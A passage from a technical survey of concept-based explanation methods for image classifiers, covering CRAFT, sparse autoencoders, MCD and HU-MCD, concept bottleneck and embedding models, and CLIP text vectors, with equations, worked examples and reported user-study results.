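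They tested whether people could understand the resulting concepts. Each of 157 participants saw images with one region highlighted and had to match the region to one of five concepts, each illustrated by example pictures. Random guessing would be correct 20% of the time.

| Network and images | NMF | k-means | PCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, ImageNet | 74% | 66% | 38% |
| Inception-V3, ImageNet | 63% | 45% | 40% |
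| ResNet50, CUB birds | 81% | 79% | 57% |

NMF produced much more readable concepts than PCA in all three settings, but its lead over k-means was statistically significant only for Inception-V3. PCA preserved the networks' predictions best, but NMF was close behind.

### CRAFT, step by step

*CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2023) combines ACE's use of image fragments with ICE's factorisation. It first collects the images that the network assigns to a class, including misclassified ones, because the aim is to explain the network and not the labels. It then cuts the images into rectangular crops and enlarges each crop to the full input size. Modern classifiers often train on crops, so these inputs are more like the training data than segments on a grey background are.

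The next step factorises the crops' activations into 25 non-negative concept vectors, V, and each crop's coefficients, U. Finding the best U and V together is computationally intractable in general, but finding either one is easy when the other is fixed. The algorithm therefore alternates between solving for U and solving for V until the error stops falling. To explain a new image, it keeps V fixed and solves only for the image's coefficients.

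Some concepts remain hard to interpret, possibly because layers near the output merge different properties of a class. CRAFT can split such a concept by taking the 10% of crops with the highest coefficients for it, recording their activations at an earlier layer and factorising those activations. This produces sub-concepts, which the user can split again.

CRAFT then measures how much each concept affects the output. It multiplies each coefficient by a random number between 0 and 1, rebuilds the activation and runs the head to get a class score Y. Repeating this many times gives the total Sobol index of concept i, a measure from sensitivity analysis:

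Sᵢ = E[Var(Y | M₋ᵢ)] / Var(Y)

M₋ᵢ stands for the random multipliers of all the other concepts. The numerator is the average variance of Y when those multipliers are fixed and only concept i's varies. If Y = 3M₁ + M₂, the indices are 0.9 and 0.1. If Y = M₁M₂, both are about 0.57. They add up to more than 1 because the interaction counts towards both concepts. Unlike TCAV, the index covers large changes in a concept as well as tiny ones. But it has no sign, so it doesn't show whether a concept counts for or against the class.

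The last step produces a heatmap for each concept by tracing its coefficient back to the pixels. For example, a ResNet50 classifier labelled an astronaut on the Moon as a shovel. The two most influential concepts were "dirt" and "ski pants", which the heatmaps placed on the ground and the spacesuit. Many ImageNet pictures of shovels show people clearing snow, which may explain the "ski pants" concept.

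Fel and colleagues tested whether such explanations help people. Participants studied a classifier's decisions with explanations, then predicted its decisions on new images without explanations. Between 22 and 32 people saw each concept method's explanations for each classifier. The table shows the average accuracy of their predictions over three sessions.

| Classifier | No explanation | Best heatmap method | ACE | CRAFT |
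|---|---|---|---|---|
| Husky or wolf | 62% | 82% | 71% | 94% |
| Types of leaf | 75% | 85% | 79% | 86% |
| Kit fox or red fox | 60% | 60% | 47% | 52% |

CRAFT helped most with the husky classifier, which the researchers had included to test whether people could find a bias. For leaves, it was barely better than the best heatmap. For foxes, people who saw CRAFT's explanations did worse than people who saw none, and scored close to the 50% expected from guessing.

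A separate study of 73 volunteers tested the splitting step. When asked whether a crop fitted better with a concept or with one of its sub-concepts, they chose the sub-concept about 75% of the time. Splitting also made it slightly easier to spot an intruder among five crops. Accuracy rose from 61% to 67% for laypeople and from 70% to 75% for machine-learning experts, though the experts' increase was not statistically significant.

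### Sparse autoencoders

CRAFT looks for a few dozen concepts in one class. A sparse autoencoder usually looks for thousands across a whole dataset. It has two parts:

- The encoder computes the coefficients z = ReLU(Wh + b) from an activation h. ReLU replaces negative values with zero.
- The decoder computes the reconstruction ĥ = Vz + c. The columns of V are the concept vectors, and z plays the role of one row of U.

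W, b, V and c are learned in training. Unlike NMF, the autoencoder allows negative entries in the concept vectors, and it computes the coefficients in a single step instead of solving a new optimization problem for each image.

The standard loss is the squared reconstruction error plus λ times the average size of the entries of z. The second term, the penalty, sets some coefficients to zero. Suppose there is one concept vector of length 1, and h has projection a on it. Minimising (a − z)² + λz gives z = a − λ/2 if a is above λ/2, and z = 0 otherwise. The penalty therefore removes weak concepts, but it also shrinks strong ones. The vectors need a fixed length because training could otherwise reduce the penalty by making z smaller and V larger, without changing the reconstruction.

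Roberts, Bevandić and colleagues (2026) used this version and two alternatives in *Explaining Image Similarity with Automatically Extracted Concept Activation Vectors*. The first alternative, a Top-K autoencoder, keeps the K largest coefficients and sets the others to zero. The second, a JumpReLU autoencoder, sets a coefficient to zero if it falls below a learned threshold. Neither alternative needs to shrink the coefficients it keeps.

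Sparsity can change which concepts appear. In the wheel and window example, the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) describe the mixed patch with coefficients 2 and 2, which add up to 4. A third vector of length 1 in the direction (1, 1) describes the same patch with a single coefficient of about 2.83. Because this coefficient is smaller than 4, training for sparsity can lead an autoencoder with room for the third vector to learn "wheel with window" as a single concept, even if the network treats the two parts separately.

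Sharma trained a sparse autoencoder with λ = 0.01 on about 392,000 activations from the aircraft classifier. On test images, it preserved 99.8% of the variance in the activations. Many of the 100 concepts with the strongest peak activations looked like recognisable parts, such as cockpits, fuselage windows and the struts between a biplane's wings. Others were mixed, even though the reconstruction was nearly perfect. One responded mainly to rear landing gear and sometimes to engines, but only on the Boeing 737, so it could represent a part, an aircraft family or both.

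Roberts and colleagues tested autoencoders on images with known contents, collages of four pictures that used one fixed picture for each of ten classes. They took pairs of collages that shared a concept and removed that concept from the activation of one. This reduced its similarity to the other collage in 86–95% of pairs, so the vectors carried information about the right contents. The test was easy, though, because each concept was always the same picture, whereas a concept such as a wheel varies in size, angle and lighting across ordinary photographs.

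### Concepts with more than one direction

Some concepts may need several directions, so multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD), introduced by Vielhaben and colleagues in 2023, represents each concept by a subspace, such as a line or a plane through the origin. MCD expresses each activation as a combination of as few other activations as possible, and groups activations that are used in one another's combinations. PCA within each group gives the main directions of that concept's subspace. A final subspace, at right angles to all the others, contains the part of the activations that the concept subspaces don't capture.

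If the subspaces are independent, every activation splits into one part per concept plus a remainder. When the head is a weighted sum, the class score splits the same way. Suppose "wheel" covers the first two numbers of a four-number layer, "window" covers the third and the remainder covers the fourth. With h = (1, 2, 3, 1) and weights (2, 1, 1, −1), the wheel contributes 4, the window 3 and the remainder −1, for a total score of 6. The remainder's contribution is the part of the score that the concepts don't explain. The score splits exactly only when the rest of the network is linear, which usually means at the last layer before the output.

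MCD represents a concept as a subspace spanned by several vectors, so it does not produce a concept basis in the strict sense. Its concepts can also be hard to illustrate because MCD classifies each position in a coarse grid, and the resulting blocks often cut across objects.

MCD's 2025 successor, HU-MCD, starts from segments instead. In *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery*, Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues use the Segment Anything Model, a network trained on outlines drawn by people, to divide 400 images per class into regions. They pass a mask through the network along with each image, so that later layers process only the region inside it. This avoids stretching the segment or surrounding it with grey. The grouping and PCA steps are the same as in MCD.

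They compared the methods with 41 participants, who matched highlighted regions to one of five concepts.

| Method | Correct matches | Concepts people recognised | Recognised and given a unique description |
|---|---|---|---|
| HU-MCD | 70% | 67% | 61% |
| ACE | 43% | 46% | 38% |
| MCD | 31% | 50% | 38% |

People recognised half of MCD's concepts but often could not tell them apart. The better segments seem to explain much of HU-MCD's lead, but they also bring in human judgement, because the Segment Anything Model learned from people what counts as a separate thing. HU-MCD is therefore less likely to find a pattern that crosses the boundaries between those things. The study covered only ten ImageNet classes and left out ICE and CRAFT.

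### Searching for a rotation

Bau and colleagues had shown that a random rotation makes a layer's axes much harder to interpret. In *Unsupervised Interpretable Basis Extraction for Concept-Based Visual Explanations*, Doumanoglou, Asteriadis and Zarpalas (2023) ask whether a well-chosen rotation can make the axes easier to interpret than the original ones.

They start from an observation about mutually exclusive concepts. A patch of a car is not also a patch of sky or of an aeroplane, so a good set of concept detectors should give few positive answers for any one patch. Their method looks for vectors w₁, w₂, … of length 1, all at right angles, and gives each a detector

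yᵢ = σ((wᵢ·h − bᵢ)/Mᵢ)

where σ squashes any number into the range from 0 to 1, bᵢ is a threshold and Mᵢ controls how sharp the transition is. Training minimises a weighted sum of four terms:

- The sparsity term is the entropy of a patch's detector outputs after scaling them to add up to 1. It is lowest when a single detector accounts for the whole total.
- The maximum activation term requires that detector to be confident. Without it, outputs of 0.01 and 0 would count as perfectly sparse, although neither detector has found anything.
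- The inactive classifier term penalises detectors that respond to too few patches, so that one detector cannot take them all.
- The maximum margin term favours a wide gap between positive and negative answers.

The concept vectors must be at right angles to keep the concepts independent. If the vectors for "car" and "red" were less than 90 degrees apart, moving an activation towards "car" would also raise its reading for "red". Even when Doumanoglou and colleagues spread more than 64 vectors as far apart as possible, the angles were close to 90 degrees, so there was little to gain from using wider angles for mutually exclusive concepts. They acknowledge that their basis does not suit concepts that occur together, such as cars and car doors.

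As further support, they measured the angles between the vectors of a basis fitted to labelled concepts with other researchers' method. The angles averaged 86 degrees in one network and 88 in another. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because even random directions in a 512-dimensional space are nearly always within a few degrees of a right angle.

Each vector was named by comparing it with a labelled dataset, then scored on how well it located its concept. For ResNet18, the rotated axes scored higher than the original ones, both in total and when each concept counted once. For VGG16, only the total improved clearly. The basis fitted to labels covered more distinct concepts, but the rotated basis had a higher total because several of its vectors often matched the same concept. Some concepts may have more than one direction, or the basis may simply contain duplicates.

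### Using the network's predictions to choose the vectors

All the methods so far choose their vectors from the activations alone, even if they measure importance afterwards, so they can miss a small difference that decides the prediction. Suppose a layer produces (10, 0) for one image and (10, 1) for another, and the log-odds of the class are 8h₂ − 4, where h₂ is the second activation. The class probabilities are then about 2% and 98%. The best reconstruction with one concept vector gives about (10, 0.5) for both images. This loses only 0.25% of the activations' squared size, but it changes both probabilities to about 50%.

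In *On Completeness-Aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (2020), Yeh, Kim and colleagues train the concept vectors together with a small network that rebuilds the activation from the concept scores. Training also requires the vectors to preserve enough information for the original head to predict the label from the rebuilt activation. Two further loss terms keep each vector close to a group of similar patches and separate from the other vectors. Their importance measure, ConceptSHAP, then divides the credit for the accuracy among the concepts.

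Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues (2025), in *FACE*, add a similar requirement to NMF. They minimise

½‖A − UVᵀ‖² + λ·KL(p‖q)

where p holds the class probabilities that the head computes from the original activations, and q those it computes from the reconstruction. The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(p‖q) is the sum of p·log(p/q) over the classes, and is zero only when the two sets of probabilities are the same. Pinsker's inequality turns it into a guarantee: the absolute differences between p and q add up to at most √(2·KL). A small reconstruction error gives no such guarantee, as the example with (10, 0) and (10, 1) shows.

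FACE's explanations can differ from CRAFT's. For pictures of rabbits, CRAFT's top concept was the head, and FACE's was the fur on the body. FACE's reconstructions preserved the network's predictions better in tests on three datasets. But λ needs tuning, and the best values ranged from about 10⁻⁵ on ImageNet to 10⁵ on a dataset of faces. Bhusal and colleagues did not test whether people understand the concepts.

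The added term also leaves part of the original problem unsolved, because it depends only on the product UVᵀ and so gives the same score to any two factorisations with the same product. It affects which information the concepts keep, but not how that information is split between them.

### Different runs, different vectors

Critics object that an explanation should not depend on the random numbers used to start an algorithm. In the wheel and window example, k-means can put the mixed patch in either cluster, depending on the starting point.

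NMF had only one solution there, apart from the order and length of the vectors, because two of the patches each contained a single concept. If the activations are (2, 1), (1, 2) and (3, 3) instead, the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) reproduce them exactly, and so do (2, 1) and (1, 2). Fel and colleagues acknowledge that CRAFT's solutions may not be unique but say their results varied little between runs. However, those results were curves showing how the output changes as concepts are removed or added, and two different sets of vectors could produce similar curves.

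The problem is more serious for sparse autoencoders, which learn many more vectors. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders with 131,000 concepts on one layer of a language model, changing only the random seed. Just 30% of the concepts appeared in both runs. Autoencoders with the standard penalty were more stable than Top-K ones.

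*Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) addresses this in vision models by requiring every concept vector to be a weighted average of real activations, with non-negative weights that add up to 1. A relaxed version allows small departures from this rule. The constraint stops the vectors from drifting into parts of the space that contain no data, and repeated runs agree much more closely.

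For the activations (2, 1), (1, 2) and (3, 3), this rule excludes (1, 0) and (0, 1) and leaves (2, 1) and (1, 2) as the only exact solution with non-negative coefficients. Stability makes an explanation reproducible, which is necessary for checking it, but a stable explanation can still be wrong. If the network had separate directions for wheels and windows, each vector in this solution would mix the two.

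### How many concepts to look for

Researchers also have to choose the number of concepts. ACE and CRAFT use 25 per class, Zhang and colleagues used 10 in their study with people, and Sharma used 8,192 for a whole dataset. The choice affects what counts as a concept. Removing one concept from a large set has smaller side effects, which Roberts and colleagues attribute to the set's finer-grained concepts. Finer-grained concepts can also look redundant. ACE returned wavy, calm and shiny sea as three separate concepts with similarly high scores, and Ghorbani and colleagues could not tell whether the network represents them differently or they should be one concept.

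One way to choose the number of concepts is to base it on a measurement. Zhang and colleagues suggest setting a target for how well the reconstruction must preserve the network's predictions, then choosing the number of concepts to meet it. Bhusal and colleagues tried between 5 and 50 concepts and found that the gains levelled off after about 25 on ImageNet and on COCO, another collection of everyday photographs. HU-MCD uses the average number of segments per image, which is less arbitrary than a fixed number but depends on the images rather than the network.

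CRAFT's recursive splitting makes the initial number of concepts less important, because the user can start with a few broad concepts and divide only the unclear ones. This may be the most realistic approach, since "sea" and "wavy sea" can both be useful descriptions of the same activations.

### Naming the vectors

To name a vector, a person usually looks at the images with the highest coefficients and decides what they have in common. Fel and colleagues warn that some concepts are hard to label and that this step can reintroduce confirmation bias. For example, people who expect a classifier to use wheels may call a vector "wheel" even though it also responds to round windows. The images with the highest coefficients may also not represent the rest. Sharma examined the top 50 patches for each concept, which gives little evidence of what a weaker response means.

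Defenders of unsupervised methods can answer that a bad name does less damage than a bad set of examples does in a supervised method, because the name doesn't change the vector and others can inspect the same images and disagree. Naming can also be partly automated. Doumanoglou and colleagues matched their vectors to a dataset with labelled regions, and other methods use models that connect images with text. Both approaches limit names to a fixed vocabulary, but only after the vectors have been found, so people can still inspect a vector that has no match.

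## Training concept vectors as part of the network

Computing concept vectors for a finished network does not change its predictions. Koh and colleagues instead make the concepts a step in the prediction, so a doctor using their arthritis model can change one finding and see whether the predicted severity changes. This tests explanations such as "without the narrowed joint space, the network would not have predicted severe arthritis".

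Training a network on concepts also makes them easier to identify from its activations. Koh and colleagues fitted linear classifiers to the activations of an ordinary bird classifier, and these got 9% of the concept labels wrong, compared with 3% for networks trained to predict the concepts. If experts already know which concepts matter, it makes sense to train the network to predict them.

### The parts of a concept bottleneck model

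The general definition in Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, has three parts:

- The concept encoder g turns an image x into k concept representations ĉ₁, …, ĉₖ, each a list of m numbers.
- The scoring function s turns the representations into k scores between 0 and 1. The score p̂ᵢ estimates the probability that concept i is present.
- The label predictor f, which is the head, turns the representations into a probability for each label.

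In the simplest version, m is 1 and each representation is its own score. In other versions, f receives more than the scores, so someone who reads only the scores misses part of the input to f.

Training uses two losses. For an image with concept labels cᵢ (1 if the concept is present and 0 if not), the concept loss is

L_c = −Σᵢ [cᵢ log p̂ᵢ + (1 − cᵢ) log(1 − p̂ᵢ)]

The task loss L_y is the negative log of the probability that f assigns to the correct label. To turn an ordinary network into a bottleneck model, Koh and colleagues only resize one layer to k units and add the concept loss.

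### Independent, sequential and joint training

The two losses can shape the network in three ways:

- Independent training fits g to the concept labels and f to the true concept values. The two parts meet only at test time, when f receives predicted concepts.
- Sequential training fits g in the same way, then fits f to the concepts that g predicts.
- Joint training fits both parts at once by minimising L_y + λL_c, where λ sets the weight of the concepts.

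As λ approaches zero, joint training turns into ordinary training without concepts. As λ grows very large, it approaches sequential training.

The table gives the errors Koh and colleagues measured. The X-ray columns show the root mean square error on a severity scale from 0 to 3, and the bird columns show the share of answers that were wrong.

| Training | X-ray severity | X-ray concepts | Bird species | Bird concepts |
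|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 0.529 | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 0.527 | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 0.543 | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| No concepts | 0.441 | – | 17.5% | – |

Independent training keeps the concepts closest to their labels, because the task loss never reaches g and f learns only from true concept values. The drawback is that f first receives incorrect concepts at test time. *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) presents sequential training as a compromise that removes this mismatch while still preventing the task loss from affecting the concepts. In the table, sequential training performs slightly better than independent training on X-rays but no better on birds.

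Joint training lets the task loss reshape the concepts. Suppose two species both have black wings, and g gives the concept a score of 0.95 for one and 0.99 for the other. Both scores correctly indicate black wings, and the concept losses are 0.05 and 0.01. With λ = 0.01, the value used for birds, the less confident score adds only 0.0004 more to the total loss than the other. But the label predictor f receives logits, the numbers that a sigmoid function turns into probabilities, and these are 2.9 and 4.6. It can therefore tell the species apart by how strongly the network predicts black wings. Information that a concept's score carries beyond the concept itself is called leakage.

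The bird results fit this account, since joint training lowers the concept error by only 0.3 points but the species error by more than 4. *Understanding and Enhancing Robustness of Concept-based Models* (2022) associates joint training with higher accuracy and sequential training with more robust concepts. It also describes a hybrid that trains g alone first and then both parts together.

### Concept embedding models

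A single score per concept leaves little room for information that the concept set lacks. If two species share all their concept labels, a label predictor that receives only true concept values cannot separate them. Hybrid bottlenecks add extra units with no assigned meaning, but the label predictor can come to rely on these units instead of the concepts. *Concept Embedding Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues, 2022) gives each concept a vector instead of a single score and supervises the whole vector.

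The model processes an image in five steps:

1. A standard network turns the image into activations h.
2. For each concept i, one small layer computes an "on" vector ĉᵢ⁺ from h, and another computes an "off" vector ĉᵢ⁻. Both have m entries.
3. A scoring function reads the two vectors together and outputs the probability p̂ᵢ that the concept is present. All concepts share the same scoring weights.
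4. The model mixes the two vectors: ĉᵢ = p̂ᵢĉᵢ⁺ + (1 − p̂ᵢ)ĉᵢ⁻.
5. It joins the k mixed vectors into one list of k·m numbers, and a linear label predictor turns this list into a label.

For example, if the "on" vector is (2, 1), the "off" vector is (0, 3) and the probability is 0.8, the mixture is (1.6, 1.4). An expert who knows that the concept is present sets the probability to 1, which changes the mixture to (2, 1).

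Training is joint, with an added step called RandInt. For each image, RandInt has a 25% chance of replacing each p̂ᵢ with the true value cᵢ. When p̂ᵢ is replaced and the concept is present, the mixture is exactly the "on" vector, so the task loss adjusts that vector and not the "off" vector. This gives the two vectors separate roles and trains the label predictor on corrected concepts.

Using vectors instead of single scores raises accuracy most when the concept set is incomplete. On a synthetic task of this kind, the model beat single-score bottlenecks by up to 45 percentage points. On celebrity faces with six concepts and 256 classes, it was about 5 points more accurate than a network without concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues also trained the model on a random quarter of the CUB concepts, then used a linear classifier to predict the rest from the bottleneck. Accuracy was 94.3%,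 against 91.8% for a hybrid bottleneck of the same size. They take this as a sign that the vectors are more interpretable, but it also shows that the vectors for 28 named concepts contain a good deal of information about the other 84.

### Averaging the vectors into a concept basis

A concept embedding model has no fixed vector for "white wing", because it computes a new pair for every image. To obtain a concept basis, Raman and colleagues average the "on" vectors over the set Aᵢ of training images that have the concept:

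vᵢ = (1/|Aᵢ|) Σ ĉᵢ⁺(x), summed over the images x in Aᵢ

The average discards the differences between images, which can be large. When Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues plotted the vectors for "has white wings", images with and without the concept formed two clear clusters. Each contained smaller clusters, and an image's nearest neighbours were mostly birds of the same type. If the "on" vector is (4, 0) for gulls and (0, 4) for terns, the average over equal numbers of each is (2, 2), which matches no image. The average also depends on how often each species appears. With three times as many gulls as terns, it is (3, 1).

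Averaging the "on" vectors also leaves out the "off" vectors. Switching a concept from off to on changes the input to the label predictor by ĉᵢ⁺ − ĉᵢ⁻. If the "on" vector is (2, 1) and the "off" vector is (2, 0) for every image, the switch changes only the second number, but the averaged vector (2, 1) points mostly along the first axis.

The averages of different concepts are also hard to compare, because each concept has its own layers for producing vectors and the label predictor has separate weights for each concept's entries. Only the shared scoring function links the third entry for "white wing" to the third entry for "white tail". Two concepts can therefore affect the label in the same way and still have very different vectors.

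This may explain why the averaged basis performed poorly. Raman and colleagues trained models on CUB with different random seeds and compared each concept's three nearest neighbours between runs. The overlap was 3%, which is what random neighbours would give with 112 concepts. Relational faithfulness, computed from the same kind of overlap, was 6%. These figures suggest that the averages summarise the model poorly, but not that its predictions are unreliable, because the label predictor never uses the averages.

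### Modelling uncertainty and dependence

In 2023, Kim, Jung and colleagues (a different group from the one behind TCAV) introduced probabilistic concept bottleneck models, which replace each concept's vector with a Gaussian distribution over vectors. A wider distribution indicates more uncertainty about the concept, and this uncertainty carries through to the label. *Tell Me How Sure You Are* (2026) reports that on CUB and AwA2, a set of animal photographs, uncertainty rose when the relevant part of the picture was hidden, and higher uncertainty went with lower accuracy. The measure is not always reliable. *Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization* (2025) includes randomly chosen test images in which a concept is hard to see but its uncertainty is low.

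These distributions treat the entries as independent, so they cannot represent how concepts vary together. *Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Vandenhirtz, Laguna and colleagues, 2024) returns to one logit per concept and models the dependence between concepts directly. For each image, the network predicts the mean μ and covariance matrix Σ of a Gaussian over all the logits. It then draws logits from this Gaussian, samples a 0 or 1 for each concept, and passes only the sampled values to the label predictor.

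Correcting concept i now also changes the others. The mean logit of concept j moves by

(Σⱼᵢ/Σᵢᵢ)(ηᵢ′ − μᵢ)

where ηᵢ′ is the corrected logit. Suppose "yellow body" has a mean logit of −1 and "yellow crown" one of −0.5, with variances of 1 and a covariance of 0.8. Correcting the body to a logit of 2 is a shift of 3, so the crown moves up by 2.4 to 1.9. Its probability at the mean rises from 38% to 87% without anyone looking at the crown.

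When a concept is present, Koh and colleagues set its corrected logit to a fixed value, the 95th percentile of its training logits. If the network's original logit was already higher, the correction lowers it and pushes related concepts in the wrong direction. Vandenhirtz and colleagues avoid this by searching a 99% confidence region for a value that moves the logit in the right direction.

Accuracy on CUB before any correction was 69.9%, compared with 67.7% for a similar bottleneck without the dependence and 69.6% for a concept embedding model. The concept probabilities were better calibrated, with an average gap between confidence and accuracy of 1.9%, compared with 2.4% and 3.3% for the other two models. An earlier design, which predicts each concept from the image and all the concepts before it in a fixed order, took 15 times as long at test time.

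The stochastic model stores relationships between concepts in Σ instead of in the angles between concept vectors. The network computes Σ as LLᵀ, where L is a triangular matrix, so the dot product of rows i and j of L is the covariance of concepts i and j. The rows of L therefore form a concept basis whose similarities reflect the learned dependence between concepts. By default, this basis differs between images. A variant with one Σ for the whole dataset has a single basis and reaches 68.2% accuracy on CUB.

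### Adding a residual channel

*Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) adds 20 unnamed units, called residuals, to carry information that the concepts lack, since modelling the dependence between concepts does not supply it. The residuals are included in the same Gaussian as the concepts, so correcting a concept can also update the residuals. Earlier residual channels stayed the same after a correction.

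The unnamed units, or residuals, could also let the network predict the label largely without the concepts. An extra loss counters this by penalising wrong labels predicted after all the concepts are set to their true values and the residuals are updated to match. This loss matters more as the number of residuals grows. With 500 residuals and no extra loss, correcting the concepts barely changed the accuracy.

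Marcou and colleagues tested the models on CUB and AwA2 with full and reduced concept sets. The table shows task accuracy before any correction.

| Model | Birds, 112 concepts | Birds, 22 concepts | Animals, 85 concepts | Animals, 9 concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck with 0/1 concepts | 69.6% | 47.9% | 92.3% | 68.2% |
| Stochastic bottleneck | 71.3% | 49.0% | 91.9% | 68.4% |
| Concept embedding model | 70.5% | 64.8% | 92.6% | 91.9% |
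| Residual stochastic bottleneck | 71.8% | 68.2% | 92.8% | 91.8% |
| Linear classifier given true concepts | 100% | 84.9% | 100% | 76.2% |

The models are about equally accurate with full concept sets, but the two designs with extra capacity are much more accurate with reduced sets. With nine concepts, their accuracy on animal classification is about 16 points higher than that of a linear classifier given the true values of those concepts. Much of the information they use is therefore not in the concepts that the explanation names.

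The link between concepts and residuals can also be weak. Marcou and colleagues point out that the means of the two may vary together across images even when the two have little covariance within any one image. In that case, correcting a concept hardly changes the residuals.

### Splitting concepts into sub-concepts

*Hierarchical Concept-Based Interpretable Models* (Hill, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026) uses the variation among a concept's vectors that averaging discards. If the vectors for "contains vegetables" fall into groups, the groups may correspond to onions and carrots, even though nobody labelled either. The paper's method, Concept Splitting, trains a concept embedding model and collects its vectors for one concept. It then fits one sparse autoencoder to the vectors from images where the model predicts the concept, and another to the vectors from images where it doesn't. Each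 pattern an autoencoder finds becomes a candidate sub-concept, and the images that activate it become its positive examples for training a new, hierarchical model.

In the new model, the "on" vector of a parent concept is the sum of its sub-concepts' vectors, each weighted by its probability. The parent's own probability averages two estimates, one from the most likely sub-concept of its presence and one from the most likely sub-concept of its absence. If the most likely sub-concept of "contains fruit" is "contains apples" at 0.9, and the most likely sub-concept of its absence has a probability of 0.3, the result is (0.9 + (1 − 0.3))/2 = 0.8. When an expert confirms one sub-concept, the model sets the others under the same parent to zero. This rule seems too strict, because confirming onions sets carrots to zero even in a picture that shows both.

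Hill and colleagues matched the discovered sub-concepts to labelled concepts they had held back. The new model predicted the matched sub-concepts with an average area under the ROC curve between 0.85 and 0.93 on five datasets, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. These averages leave out every sub-concept without a good match. ImageNet has no concept labels, so CLIP supplied the names and 20 people judged them. The judges accepted the name as an example of the parent concept, or as the same thing, in 68% of cases, and agreed that an image showed the named sub-concept in 55%. For random words and images, the figures were 4% and 1%. Task accuracy stayed within 2 points of the concept embedding model's.

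The hierarchical model shows how sub-concepts make up a parent, but not why it detected the sub-concepts. *Interpretable Hierarchical Concept Reasoning through Attention-Guided Graph Learning* (2025) predicts concepts from other concepts using learned logical rules, which a person can read and change. A neural network still selects the rule for each image.

### Training without concept labels

Earlier work tried to keep the joint training without requiring concept labels. *A Framework for Learning Ante-hoc Explainable Models via Concepts* (Sarkar, Vijaykeerthy and colleagues, 2021) adds a layer of concept scores to an ordinary classifier. The method trains a decoder to rebuild the image from these scores, and a second classifier to reproduce the main network's prediction from them. The losses from these two tasks replace concept labels, though the method can use labels where they exist.

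Without concept labels, Sarkar and colleagues' model reached 65.1% accuracy on ImageNet, against 58.6% for an earlier self-explaining network. On CUB, it reached 63.1% without labels and 65.3% with them, compared with 64.2% for a concept bottleneck model. The concepts influence training, but the main network predicts the class without using the concept scores. Sarkar and colleagues chose this separation to protect accuracy, but it gives up the main advantage of a bottleneck, which is that predictions depend on the concepts.

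*Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models* (2025) presents a later model that does make its predictions through concepts learned without concept labels. In one example, the input is a picture of the digits two and six, and the label is their sum. The two concepts that mattered most for the answer, eight, corresponded to those digits.

### What the approach costs

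The most obvious cost is labelling, since a standard bottleneck model needs every concept marked on every training image. Koh and colleagues reply that good concepts can reduce the number of images needed. On the X-rays, a bottleneck model trained on a quarter of the data matched an ordinary network trained on all of it. For a simple linear case with d inputs and k concepts, they prove that, with enough data, the bottleneck's excess error divided by the ordinary model's is at most

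[(k/d)σ_Y² + σ_C²]/(σ_Y² + σ_C²)

where σ_C² is the noise in the concepts and σ_Y² the noise in the label. With 10 concepts, 1,000 inputs and concept noise a tenth as large as label noise, the ratio is at most 0.1. If the two kinds of noise are equal, the bound rises to about 0.5. The saving therefore depends on concepts that are few and easy to label reliably. This suits medicine, where doctors already examine each image and further patients are expensive to recruit. On the birds, the bottleneck needed no fewer images. Language models can also supply the concepts, at the price of less reliable labels.

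Retraining is also a drawback, because a hospital that wants to understand a classifier it already uses would get explanations of a new one, with its own errors.

Accuracy may fall, as it did for birds, or rise slightly, as it did for X-rays. A bottleneck can also be more accurate than an ordinary network when the test images differ from the training images. Koh and colleagues pasted each bird species onto its own type of background for training and shuffled the backgrounds for testing. The ordinary network misclassified 63% of the birds and the joint bottleneck 48%. The bottleneck probably did better because several species share each concept, so the concept is less closely tied to any one background. Large losses in accuracy come from incomplete concept sets, and the designs that avoid these losses let the network use information outside the named concepts.

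This raises doubt about whether a score measures the concept it is named after. The concept loss rewards correct answers, however the network reaches them. Every training image of a species has the same CUB labels, so a network could learn to recognise the species and infer its wing colour from that. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) was an early attempt to check which parts of an image the scores respond to. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that concept representations often contain more information than their names suggest, but argues that excluding the extra information would not make the explanations complete. If "scales" is missing from the concept set, a strict bottleneck still cannot explain how to recognise a reptile, and it will recognise fewer reptiles.

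## Taking concept vectors from text

Models trained on captioned images can turn any phrase into a concept vector, so images do not have to be labelled with concepts. Supporters argue that such a model already has a vector for "striped", so anyone who can name a concept can add it to the basis.

### How captions put words and pictures in one space

CLIP, the best-known of these models, has an image encoder and a text encoder that output vectors of the same length. Radford and colleagues at OpenAI trained it on 400 million captioned images from the web and released it in 2021. Each training step takes a batch of images with their captions and computes the cosine similarity of every image vector uᵢ with every caption vector tⱼ. The loss for image i is

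−log [exp(uᵢ·tᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(uᵢ·tⱼ/τ)]

where the vectors have length 1 and τ is a learned number that sets how much small differences count. A second loss compares each caption with all the images in the same way. Training therefore moves an image towards its own caption and away from the other captions in the batch.

After training, the dot product of a picture's vector with the vector for "striped" roughly measures how well the word would fit the picture as a caption. A picture of a zebra should score higher than a picture of a plain wall, so the text vector can serve as a concept vector.

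Image and caption vectors occupy different parts of the space. Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)*, found that two images usually have a clearly positive cosine, as do two captions, but the cosine of an image with a caption is closer to zero. The loss allows this because it depends only on differences between cosines. An image whose cosine is 0.3 with its own caption and 0.1 with the others has the same loss as one with cosines of 0.8 and 0.6.

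This modality gap matters little when a method only ranks images against a single phrase. Let μ be the average image vector, and write an image vector as h = μ + δ. Its score against a phrase with vector c is μ·c + δ·c. The first term is the same for every image, so it doesn't affect the ranking. The gap matters more when a method compares the scores of different phrases or reconstructs an image vector from text vectors.

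### Classifying images by their scores on phrases

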